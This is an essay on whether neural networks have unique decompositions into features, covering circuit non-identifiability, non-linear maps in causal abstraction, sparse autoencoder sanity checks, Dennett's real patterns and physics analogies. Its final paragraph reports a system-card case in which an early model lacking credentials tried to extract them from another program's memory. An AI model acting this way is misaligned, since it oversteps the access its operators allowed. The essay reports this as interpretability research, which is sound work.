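A single neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. If it adds the two inputs, its value is 0 when both are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. A researcher who counts any value above 0 as "on" will call the neuron an OR gate, while one who counts only 2 will call it an AND gate. The roles of later neurons rule out some of these interpretations, but many remain. Part of the variety therefore comes from describing neurons in yes-or-no terms, since both researchers would agree that this neuron has three levels.

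Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that matched their steps. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. This result is harder to dismiss than the number of circuits, because interchange interventions leave the rest of the network in place. A circuit can work on its own even if the full network does not depend on it.

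The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

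Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations of a behaviour, provided that each one predicts and controls it. Researchers who want a single explanation would need stricter tests. They could require an explanation to account for all the network's states and to show that whatever it leaves out has no causal role. They could also combine several independent tests. In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one, and they doubt that a circuit should be rejected merely because it has one more node than another.

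They also consider the possibility that no test will narrow the explanations to one. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but predict the same motions. The comparison is imperfect because physicists can translate exactly between the two, while nobody has shown that the thousands of explanations of the XOR network translate into one another.

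### When the map can be anything

Before searching for an alignment, researchers have to decide what kinds of map between network and algorithm to allow. Matching each step to a group of neurons is the strictest option. Rotations allow more, and non-linear maps, which can bend and stretch the space of activations, allow more still. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen if the map could be as complicated as necessary. They proved that any algorithm that solves a task then matches any network that solves it, under these conditions:

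- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

These conditions suggest why the theorem is true. If every input produces a distinct activation, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It can link each combination of activations to the answer the algorithm would give, and then to an activation that makes the network produce that answer. The map then carries out the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network.

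Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. In their task, a language model reads a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". Their algorithm chooses the name by checking the order of the names. On language models with random weights, non-linear maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent, although these models could not do the task and the theorem therefore does not apply to them. On a model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

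The choice of map also affected where a variable seemed to be. In a small network trained to compare pairs, rotations matched the algorithm much less closely at the third layer than at earlier ones, which suggested that the information had become harder to use. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared.

### Does simplicity do the choosing?

Researchers could respond by allowing only simple maps, such as rotations. On the 410-million-parameter model, rotations came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not give a principled reason to stop at rotations. If a network stores some variables non-linearly, a researcher who allows only rotations will miss them, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

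The definition of causal abstraction puts no limit on the maps, so the researcher has to decide how simple they must be, and that decision affects which algorithms pass the test. But once the researcher has allowed only rotations, the network determines whether any rotation works. The way networks compute also gives a reason to prefer linear maps. A layer can read off a direction in one step when it multiplies its input by its weights, whereas reading a variable stored along a curve would take more computation.

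Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a map by whether it generalises. They accept that even a contrived map shows the network implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives complete control over the cases it covers. But they think it explains little unless it also predicts what the network will do with new inputs. In one test of this kind, Sutter and colleagues' maps had low interchange accuracy when the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

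They also say contrived maps are very hard to learn, but in Sutter and colleagues' main experiments this was true for only one of the three algorithms tested on the pairs task.

Generalisation is a better standard than simplicity alone, because a simple map can still fail on new inputs. But the researcher has to decide which new inputs belong to the same task, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that most tasks have no precise boundaries.

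### Linear maps can mislead too

A linear map can also pass these tests for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but that later layers ignore. The layer containing this neuron also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

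Suppose the added neuron has a value of −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The value along the verb direction is −0.5 for singular subjects, and any positive value produces "are". A sentence about a man then has the coordinates (−1, −0.5), and one about a woman has (1, −0.5). A researcher treats the diagonal between these two axes as a single feature and copies its value from the woman's sentence into the man's. This adds 1 to both coordinates, giving (0, 0.5), so "The man next to the counter" now continues with "are". The researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb.

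Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. They proved that a linear map can combine them whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along the first direction, even if the two directions are at right angles. They also produced the false link between gender and verbs in a language model, Pythia-1b.

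It is more plausible that a model represents a carry when it adds. Llama-3.1-8B gets about 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, and earlier researchers had failed to find a carry in it using rotations. With a slightly more flexible linear map, Sutter and colleagues found a plane in which interchange interventions often worked, changing 91 to 81 as in the example above. But within the plane, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. Removing the whole plane lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent.

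The ablation is strong evidence that Llama hardly uses this plane when it adds, but it is not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Interchange interventions alone would have suggested the opposite. Llama may still have a carry, since it could store one non-linearly. The same kind of map gave a different result for genuine agreement between subjects and verbs, where singular and plural sentences were already in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

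Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024, in which the direction that distinguishes the inputs has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so relying on such directions does not make an explanation false. Parasite features raise a different problem, because the model does not connect the two directions.

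### Random networks and random dictionaries

Some apparent structure comes from the method or the data. Researchers can find out how much by running the same method on an untrained network, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with a GPT-2 with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored written labels for a sample of the latents by how well the labels predicted the latents' activity. In many cases, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random weights. In a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance. The test can therefore detect the absence of structure, but networks with random weights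 still have some structure.

One possible explanation is that the structure is already present in the text. Suppose the input to a layer has the form that Peng and colleagues postulated, *x* = *Az*, with directions *A* and sparse strengths *z*. Multiplying by a table of random weights *W* gives

Wx = (WA)z

The directions differ, but the strengths are the same and just as sparse. A random network can therefore preserve patterns in the text, and an SAE can find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but did not settle which effect matters more.

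They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. In the later layers of trained models, latents responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features. In random models, most latents remained tied to one word or a few. Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores did distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. The problem is mainly with using a good average score as evidence that the model has learned the features.

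Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent is active, stayed random. The table compares these versions with ordinary SAEs.

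| Score | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying texts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most relevant to interventions because it measures whether changing latents has the intended effect on the model. SAEs with random parts scored as well as ordinary ones on this measure.

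However, the directions that could move were not entirely random. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction originally at right angles to it. Two unrelated directions almost never have a similarity that high in the 2,304 dimensions of the main model studied, so these latents could still learn a lot. Even so, successful edits are weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

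### Comparing latents with fakes

Anyone who checks thousands of latents for a link to some property will find a few false links by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical test to limit these false discoveries. He took 512 of the most active latents from an SAE trained on Pythia-70M and recorded their activations on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. For each latent he generated a fake, called a knockoff. The knockoffs are correlated with one another in the same way as the real latents but carry no extra information about whether a sentence is positive.

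A classifier then had to predict the sentiment of each sentence from the real latents and the fakes together. Each latent's score is

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its fake|

If a latent is useless for the task, its fake should get the larger weight about half the time. The number of latents that lose to their fakes by some margin is therefore an estimate of how many beat their fakes by that margin through luck. Enkhbayar set the margin so that this estimate was at most 10 per cent of the number of latents that won by it, and 129 of the 512 latents did.

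The test does not show that the rest are noise or spurious correlations, which is how Enkhbayar describes them. A latent for French text could be real and still not predict whether a review is positive. The test also measures association with sentiment, so a latent could pass even if the model never uses it. The 10 per cent limit depends on the quality of the fakes, which he generated from a bell-curve approximation that fits latents poorly if they are usually zero.

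### Control without basic parts

If an interchange intervention keeps working on new inputs, researchers have found an internal quantity that they can change with a predictable effect. For example, changing the false carry in Llama does change the model's answers, but it would be a mistake to infer that the model uses this carry to produce them. Ablation can help to expose this mistake, but even a part that the model does use may be composite, like the helium nuclei that Rutherford fired.

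Complete control does not guarantee a unique list of parts either. Geiger and colleagues describe two circuits that compare pairs of objects. One computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second does (B₂), then checks whether B₁ and B₂ agree. The other computes whether the first pair matches (D₁), but computes the final answer (D₂) directly from all four objects. No component of this circuit records whether the second pair matches, but that pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree. So the two sets of variables can be translated into each other without loss, like the fields in Coleman's two theories.

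The two circuits differ in how easy they are to intervene on. A researcher can change B₁ alone in the first circuit by overwriting one value, but getting the same effect in the second requires overwriting D₁ and rewiring D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair. The second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm if rewiring counts as an intervention, but not if only overwriting a single component counts. Researchers who disagree about which interventions count would still predict the same output for every experiment on either circuit.

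## One true decomposition, several, or none

Researchers can agree about every experiment on a circuit and still disagree about its parts, as they could with Geiger and colleagues' two circuits for comparing pairs. More experiments will not settle such a dispute. Some researchers nevertheless expect a network to have one true decomposition. Others expect several, each suited to a different purpose, and others doubt that any list of features could describe a large network completely.

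### The search for joints

Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints", a phrase that goes back to Plato, who compared good classification to cutting up an animal where its limbs naturally divide. They report broad agreement that splitting networks correctly into atomic units is still a central problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* likewise refers to "the true, disentangled features".

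Networks generalise, which is one reason to expect them to have natural divisions. A network that correctly answers sums it has never seen cannot be looking them up, so it must reuse some of its computation from one input to the next. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as a fundamental hypothesis behind the field, and the reused pieces are natural candidates for parts. But reuse does not establish that there is only one way to divide the shared computation.

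Philosophers of science who believe in electrons often argue that it would be a miracle for theories about electrons to predict so much if electrons did not exist. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts this "no miracles" argument to the entities in explanations of neural networks. On this argument, if an explanation in terms of certain features keeps succeeding, those features are probably real.

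Success is an imperfect guide, though. Physicists who thought nuclei contained electrons got the masses and charges of nuclei right. The problem is worse for networks, because Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect alignments between one tiny network and two different algorithms. At most one of those can be the single true account, so the others must succeed for some reason other than being true.

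Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem gives this position its most precise form, though nobody knows whether language models meet its conditions.

Sharkey and colleagues say that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that superposition may turn out to be a useful idea rather than a true one. They also point out that an SAE's latents depend on its training texts. SAEs trained on general text usually have no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chatbot conversations do. Sharkey and colleagues consider this a flaw, because researchers had hoped that SAEs would find the fundamental units of computation. But the example mainly shows that a dictionary can be incomplete. An SAE trained on text with few refusals is unlikely to form a latent for them, even if the model has a definite part for refusing.

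### Several decompositions for several purposes

Williams and colleagues think the search for joints rests on an unexamined assumption, which they call the "One True Decomposition". They compare networks with living things. A biologist may study an ecosystem, an organism, an organ, a cell or a molecule, and each of these contains mechanisms. A neuroscientist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step in a larger mechanism. That mechanism is no less real because the firing can itself be explained by channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane.

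They also draw on explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models that divide the same system in different ways. The best decomposition for controlling a network's outputs may not be the best for understanding how it generalises or for detecting deception. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding, not by whether it matches a unique underlying structure. Feature splitting would then be no more of a problem than a country map and a city map showing different roads.

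Williams and colleagues concede that some interpretability researchers already think this way. They hope that stating the view openly will help researchers tell real obstacles from side effects of how they chose to explain a network.

Their biological examples support only part of this. Organs consist of cells, and cells consist of molecules. SAE dictionaries of different sizes aren't nested so neatly, since a larger one can contain both compounds of the smaller one's latents and entirely new latents. A pluralist can still say that the two dictionaries cut across each other, but then the comparison with cells and molecules no longer helps.

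Differences in purpose also cannot explain why dictionaries vary between random seeds. Two SAEs trained for the same purpose, on the same activations and with the same settings apart from the seed, can share fewer than half of their latents. A pluralist could accept both dictionaries as useful. But the researcher did not choose between them for a reason, as a biologist might choose to study organs rather than cells, so at least some of the differences are arbitrary.

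### Against a complete catalogue of features

Sharkey and colleagues, following Lewis Smith, distinguish a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that networks represent some concepts as directions. It has good support, because researchers can often read a concept off a direction or change a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along one. The strong claim is that networks represent all concepts this way. Sharkey and colleagues report that experiments have refuted it for some models.

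Smith criticizes what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, which combines the strong claim with the assumption that people can understand each direction on its own. If it were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe a model.

One of his objections is that there may be no natural stock of simple concepts for the directions to represent. "Dog" seems simple, but so does "greyhound", and it is unclear whether a list of basic concepts should contain one, the other or both. Another objection is that some variables matter only inside a computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network might have a direction for such a counter, and someone who labelled it by reading the texts on which it was strong would probably misunderstand it. This second objection applies only to the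 usual way of labelling directions.

Smith's most far-reaching objection is that a system can follow a rule without representing it anywhere. Suppose a chess program looks up the rule for how knights move. Something in the program then has to apply the rule, and if that requires looking up another rule, the process never ends. At some point the program must act correctly without looking up a rule. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who points out in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a bird's wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

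Smith applies this to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess-playing program. AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it has searched through many continuations. The reasons for its preference need not be recorded anywhere inside it, so a list of its features would leave them out.

Smith's argument gives good reason to doubt that a catalogue of features could be complete, but not to doubt that a network has parts. AlphaZero's search is ordinary code that calls a neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind in the weights of a language model. The search also has parts, such as the candidate moves, the estimates of how good each position is, and the rule for combining the estimates. Describing these parts and how they interact would explain the preference.

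Some researchers are more pessimistic. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, quoted in Futrell and Mahowald's *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), think it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Geoffrey Hinton, also quoted there, said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. Futrell and Mahowald reply that linguists have found compact and accurate theories of language, which is also a complicated product of a complicated system. Such a theory doesn't have to account for everything the system does.

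### Whether features are parts of meanings

In a related dispute about what words mean, holists hold that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, because they represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together, and we can learn little from a point's position until we know its neighbours.

Grindrod (2026) explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that SAE latents suggest a different picture. If a model's activation for "king" is a sum of directions for "masculine", "royal" and "leader", perhaps the meaning of "king" consists of those simpler meanings. In a sentence about a toy lion, the model might remove "ferocious" from "lion" and add "cuddly".

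An SAE rebuilds the activation by adding directions together, but Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that this does not show the directions are parts of what the activation represents. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips will be the same, so a modest collection of them can be rearranged to make a great many words. The strips are parts of the printed words, but they have nothing to do with what the words mean.

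Grindrod then examines how Bricken and colleagues' SAE represents "growing" in the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator speaks of "growing grim about the mouth". The SAE mainly uses four latents. One responds to forms of the word "grow" and is active at 45 per cent of its maximum. The others, active at between 8 and 15 per cent, respond roughly to words ending in "-ing", words that lead up to "me" or "myself", and verbs connected with the body. Together they describe the role of "growing" in the sentence quite well, but nearly all of its meaning comes from the first latent, which is hardly simpler than the word itself. A random sample of 25 latents from a larger model included ones for roofing materials, air conditioning and the regulation of pilots, which do not look like ingredients of other meanings either. Some SAE dictionaries have 34 million entries, far more than there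 are words to analyse.

He also mentions an older problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, it should be possible to say what that is. But anything that picks out red things already picks out coloured things, so "coloured" adds nothing. The problem is worse for latents because each one has a strength, and it is hard to say what "king" would mean with half as much "royal".

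Grindrod concludes that features are further items in the same network of similarities as words, rather than ingredients of word meanings, so holism can accommodate them. His one condition is that the features can be counted. There is always another direction between any two, but he doubts that a meaningful feature lies halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning".

The condition is plausible for salt and air conditioning but less so for the days of the year, which some models arrange roughly in a circle. A point between two dates a month apart could easily represent a date in between. More importantly, Grindrod's argument is about content, and features that fail as atoms of meaning can still be parts of a network. For example, a latent for words ending in "-ing" is a poor ingredient for the meaning of "growing", but it could still correspond to something the network uses to predict the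 next word.

### Eggs and cubes

An interpretability researcher who worked on the modular addition networks has an example that separates several things people might mean by a feature. A network looks at pictures of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes, and has to name the kind of object in each. Researchers examine it on twenty pictures. Suppose that one layer stores two numbers, a colour *c*, which is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and a shape *s*, which is 1 for an egg and −1 for a cube. The next layer could then score the four possible answers like this:

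| Answer | Score | Score for a blue egg |
|---|---|---|
| Blue egg | c + s | 2 |
| Blue cube | c − s | 0 |
| Red egg | −c + s | 0 |
| Red cube | −c − s | −2 |

The obvious description of the first layer is that it has two features, colour and shape. But each kind of object also has its own direction, such as (1, 1) for blue eggs, so someone could say that the layer has four features. A third description could just list the answer for each of the twenty pictures. All three predict the network's answers on those pictures perfectly.

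The three descriptions differ in what else they predict. The list of pictures predicts nothing about a twenty-first picture. The four kinds of object cover new pictures, provided that the network treats all blue eggs alike. Only the description in terms of colour and shape would lead us to expect that a single change, such as weakening the colour direction, makes the network confuse blue with red for both eggs and cubes. It is also the shortest, and its advantage grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten yes-or-no properties would require ten features or 1,024 kinds of object.

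The researcher thinks "feature" covers a spectrum, from single memorised cases, through groups of inputs that the network treats alike, to the basic steps of the network's computation. All of them can be useful. A software tester who knows that a program handles inputs in four groups can check a few inputs from each group instead of every possible input, and someone testing a network can do the same. The researcher recommends asking which parts would appear in a compact description of the computation that suits the purpose at hand.

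The right description depends on the network as well as on the researcher's choice of a point on the spectrum. No rule connects celebrities with their birthdays, so a model that can give the dates has probably memorised them, and a list of cases may be the best available description. For the eggs and cubes, a list would miss what the network does. In practice, researchers have rarely reached the far end of the spectrum. He thinks the only features anyone can definitively call basic steps of a computation come from toy networks trained on mathematical tasks.

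### Real patterns

Dennett proposed a general test that fits this example well. He was writing about beliefs. Some philosophers thought beliefs must be definite structures in the brain, while others thought neuroscience would show that beliefs do not exist. Dennett wanted a position between the two, and started with a simpler case.

According to Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is "more efficient than the bit map", the list of every data point, even if nobody has thought of that description. For example, sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. If the dots form five black bars, a short rule is enough. If some of the dots are wrong, the sender can transmit the rule and then the exceptions. With a quarter of the dots wrong at random, an efficient code needs only about 730 bits for the exceptions.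 With half of them wrong, the code saves nothing, and the bars are no longer there.

Giving each picture a name does not pass this test, because a system of names has to cover every picture that could occur. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so each name would again take 900 bits. The list of twenty memorised pictures fails for the same reason, and so does an SAE with one latent for every data point, once the size of its dictionary is counted. Sharkey and colleagues mention total description length as a possible replacement for sparsity in training SAEs, which would bring the training closer to Dennett's test.

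Dennett's best-known example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell turns on or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, keeps its state if exactly two are, and otherwise is off. These rules are the whole physics of the grid. Yet certain groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across it. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be in a thousand ticks without calculating any cells, as long as nothing gets in its way. Enough gliders and other such objects can form a computer that plays chess, and the best way to predict what that huge pattern will do is to think about chess. Dennett concludes that gliders are real, although they appear nowhere in the rules.

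Several patterns can be real at once. In another of Dennett's examples, Jones and Brown bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong less often but has to work harder for each prediction. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to say that only one has found the real pattern. He also allows for a more radical case, in which two people interpret someone's beliefs differently and predict her behaviour equally well in the long run, but disagree about important occasions. He thinks there may be no further fact about which of them is right.

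Futrell and Mahowald apply the idea to language models, arguing that a theory of grammar can describe a real pattern in what a model does even if no circuit in the model corresponds to the theory. In a commentary on their work, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman object that this reverses Dennett's example, the Game of Life, in which simple rules produce complicated patterns. In language, a simple theory is supposed to describe something messy underneath. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life's gliders. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably nothing in their heads that consistently corresponds to this belief. Attributing the belief to them still helps predict what they will say.

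The answer is persuasive, but if a pattern can be real without corresponding to any one mechanism, then showing that a pattern is real does not show that it is a part of the network. To find parts, a researcher has to look for patterns in the weights, or in how the network responds to interventions, as well as in its behaviour.

### Whether everything becomes real

Critics have complained that Dennett's test is too generous. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that if any pattern in a set of data is real, all of them are. He starts from the fact that any data can be written as the sum of any pattern and a remainder. Oceanographers similarly divide the height of the sea into a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator, caused by the Earth's rotation; hills and valleys of 100 metres or more, caused by uneven gravity; and smaller differences caused by tides, winds and currents.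 Which patterns count as noise depends on the researcher's purpose. Astronomers once ignored the marks that atmospheric ozone left on their records of starlight, and a later researcher used them to study how ozone levels had changed.

McAllister infers from this that every pattern reflects some set of causes, since something in the world produced all the data. The inference doesn't follow. If one cause raises the sea by 6 centimetres and another by 4, the total of 10 can be written as 7 plus 3, even though no cause or combination of causes contributed exactly 7. An activation can likewise be written as a sum of directions that play no part in how the network produced it.

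Dennett's test is also stricter than this. A random pattern of 900 dots will match about half the dots in any picture. Describing the picture with it would take 900 bits for the pattern and about as many again for the exceptions, so almost every pattern that could be subtracted from the data fails the test.

Two of McAllister's other objections are harder to answer. The first is that a pattern's usefulness for compression depends on what else is in the data. He can make a spurious pattern compress the data better than a genuine one by changing the other causes that produce the data. The "French wine" latent is an example from interpretability, because it can reflect the choice of texts and not the network. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing new texts or intervening on the network, but they cannot avoid it by compressing the original data more cleverly. The second objection is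 that a pattern that predicts future data badly is still present in those data, only with more noise. Any limit on how much noise is acceptable would be a human convention. Dennett would accept this, since he lets Jones and Brown tolerate different amounts of noise.

Ladyman and Don Ross have tried to tighten the test by requiring that a real pattern support predictions and that no more economical pattern make it redundant. McAllister objects that this allows at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that there is no reason to think there is only one. For networks, the stricter test would turn Dennett's position back into the search for one true decomposition.

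Millhouse (2021) suggests asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to translate the system's states into it. This test rules out the complicated maps that Sutter and colleagues used to match networks with algorithms, since a map that works like a lookup table needs a very long program. But shortness is a matter of degree, so the test would not always settle which of two reasonable decompositions is better.

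Even a pattern that passes all these tests may not reflect anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found well-labelled latents in networks with random weights, and these latents probably describe patterns already present in the text. Those patterns are real by Dennett's standard, but they are facts about English.

### How closely physics matches

In physics, what counts as elementary can depend on the choice of basic fields, scale or formulation. Each of these has a counterpart in interpretability, but some of the comparisons are better than others.

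*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* observes that researchers can intervene on every kind of unit they call a feature, from neurons to the nodes of circuits. Choosing a method, and with it the kind of unit to treat as basic, is a little like choosing which fields to put in a Lagrangian. The match is only partial. An elementary Higgs field and technicolor were rival accounts of the same particles, and they made different predictions about what a collider would find. SAEs describe activations and parameter decomposition describes weights, so they often aren't rivals in this sense. They compete only where they disagree about what will happen when a researcher removes or changes something, and in those cases experiments can decide between them, as they can in physics.

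The comparison between dictionary size and energy is the weakest of the three. A larger dictionary usually gives a finer description, but it mixes new latents with compounds of old ones, whereas physicists know how quarks make up a proton. Dictionary size also depends on the researcher's decisions and budget, while the energy of a collision is a fact about the collision. The amount of detail an explanation has to capture is a better counterpart for energy. For example, the middle layer of the modular addition network as a whole multiplies, and its neurons approximate an integral. Both descriptions are correct, and the second explains how the layer multiplies.

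Equivalent formulations in physics have the closest counterparts in neural networks. A researcher can rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to compensate, or change the angle between the "pet" and "dog" directions and adjust the strengths. Nguyen's two ways of ordering the numbers on a clock describe the same weights. In each case, one version translates exactly into the other, as Coleman's two theories do, and no experiment on the network could favour either version. In Nguyen's example, as in Coleman's, a description that is very complicated in one version becomes simple in the other.

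Most disagreements between decompositions aren't of this kind, though. Two SAEs trained with different seeds leave different errors, and nobody has a formula that turns one dictionary into the other, so the evidence doesn't support calling them dual descriptions of the same features.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference is that researchers already know everything about a network at the lowest level. They have every weight and can calculate every activation, just as someone who knows the rules of the Game of Life can calculate every cell. Particle physicists know a good deal about protons and quarks but are looking for something unknown underneath. The CMS Collaboration's search for structure inside quarks could have found a new kind of matter. No comparable discovery is possible underneath a feature, because researchers already have all the numbers that make it up.

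Features therefore resemble gliders in the Game of Life, or holes in a semiconductor, more than quarks. They are effective descriptions of something whose smaller parts nobody disputes. A feature has smaller parts too, because a direction is a list of numbers and many weights contribute to it. Calling a feature atomic can only mean that a good description at the same level would not break it down further, and that depends on what makes a description good.

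Physicists may disagree about which particles are elementary because they lack data, and a larger accelerator may settle the matter. Interpretability researchers can copy a network, run it on any input and change any number in it. If they still cannot agree on its parts, it may be because a full search would take too much computation, or because they have not agreed on what counts as a part.

Physicists also have precise theories that connect their levels of description. For example, when they describe pions without mentioning quarks, they can estimate the size of the resulting error. Interpretability has few such theories. Yip and colleagues proved that a layer approximates an integral to within a stated error, but their proof concerns a network that adds numbers on a clock. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle connects small dictionaries with large ones, but its guarantee is far too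 weak to apply to a real model. The theory of causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to match a simpler algorithm, but it doesn't predict which algorithms a network will match.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has not yet agreed on a formal definition of a mechanistic description. It suggests that a theory of how networks learn could make the field's assumptions precise and explain why particular mechanisms form during training. Sharkey and colleagues have similar hopes for theories of why networks generalise, but report that nobody has yet turned one into a method for finding parts.

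Finally, the list of elementary particles is short and applies everywhere. The Standard Model has a few dozen kinds of particle, and every electron is exactly like every other. A dictionary of features may have millions of entries and describes one trained model. Some features do recur in other models, but most of the latents in Peng and colleagues' largest dictionaries did not. A list of features is therefore more like a description of one species' anatomy than a table of particles, since some organs have close relatives in other animals but many details do not.

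## What may be claimed about a decomposed model

AI developers already use features to describe publicly available models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Anthropic also uses features in its system cards, the testing reports it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists SAE features among the company's practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

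Work of this kind leads to four sorts of claim:

- **Existence:** the model has a feature for some property.
- **Absence:** the model has no such feature, or the feature was inactive.
- **Completeness:** the listed parts are all the parts.
- **Identity:** the same feature is present after further training.

The choice of method and dictionary affects some of these claims much more than others.

### Existence

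Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To find out how, Lindsey and colleagues used a method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents to imitate Haiku's neuron layers. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which the nodes are mostly active latents and the edges show how strongly one node contributes to another. In the graph for this prompt, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to produce "Austin".

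The graph describes the transcoder, so the researchers tested the account on Haiku itself. They suppressed the Texas latents and switched on California latents, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that Haiku represents the state and uses it to choose the city. An interchange intervention between the two prompts, for example, could test the same claim without a dictionary. But the experiment does not show that Haiku has a single unit for Texas, because Lindsey and colleagues had grouped several latents by hand, including one that responds to Texan law and government. Another dictionary might split Texas into different latents and still support the claim that Haiku represents the state.

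Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A classifier that can detect a property in the activations supports a claim near the bottom of this scale, but claims near the top require an intervention, as in the Texas experiment.

Even when researchers have intervened on a latent, its label can be a poor guide to its effects. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes an early version of the model that needed credentials it did not have and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the attempt. Suppressing or strengthening the latent made the model less likely to search for credentials. When the latent was suppressed, the model pursued the task by ordinary means, and when it was strengthened,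 the model often refused to continue. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and a negative attitude towards it. The model does seem to represent risky code, but more activity in this latent does not always mean more risky behaviour.

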